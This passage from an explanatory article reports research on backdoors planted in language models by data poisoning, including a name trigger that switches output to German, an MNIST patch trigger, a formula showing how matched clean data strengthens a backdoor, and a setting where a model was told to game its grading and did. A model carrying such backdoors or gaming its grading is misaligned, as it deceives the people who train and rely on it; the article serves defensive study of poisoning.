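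The third result is the smallest but perhaps the most worrying. In the poisoned examples, a model was told to game the way its work was graded, and it did. Developers use such instructions to keep the bad behavior from spreading to other situations. The untrained model gave harmful or hostile answers 4.3% of the time, so the poisoned data alone had almost no effect. The training set was a fixed size in this test, so the stronger effect came from fewer poisoned examples.

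The last row comes from a small MNIST classifier with a white patch as the trigger. The attacker poisoned images of the digits 0 to 4, and the trigger almost always worked on those digits, with or without clean data. The clean data made the trigger also work on digits the attacker had not poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael) always occur together, so training can link German to the task instead of the name. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule this out. In their simple regression model, the strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

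L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant *a* represents how much the model's response to the task resists change, and *c* represents the same for its response to the trigger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

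The formula predicts that unrelated clean data will not help the attacker. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced the rate to 0%, as predicted. But the formula doesn't explain why a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the German backdoor from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it. The language models in these experiments were small, with about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the fine-tuning used a method that trains a small set of added weights.

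These results do not contradict those of Souly and colleagues. Their fine-tuning data always included equal numbers of poisoned requests with the trigger and harmful requests without it, and each request without the trigger was followed by a refusal. The data therefore probably contained the contrast between requests with and without the trigger from the start, so further clean data added little.

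The experiments by Clarke and colleagues also don't show that repairing a finished model with clean data is dangerous. In those experiments, the poisoned examples stayed in the training set, and the clean examples helped the model learn what distinguished the poisoned ones. A recipient who repairs a downloaded model trains it only on clean examples, as in fine-pruning. The repair can fail or be temporary, but it gives the model no new examples that pair the trigger with the bad behavior.

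A recipient who adapts a model with data from outside sources also becomes a data collector. If she tests one supplier's data by fine-tuning a model on it alone, she may see no effect, but then create a backdoor when she combines that data with good data for the same task.
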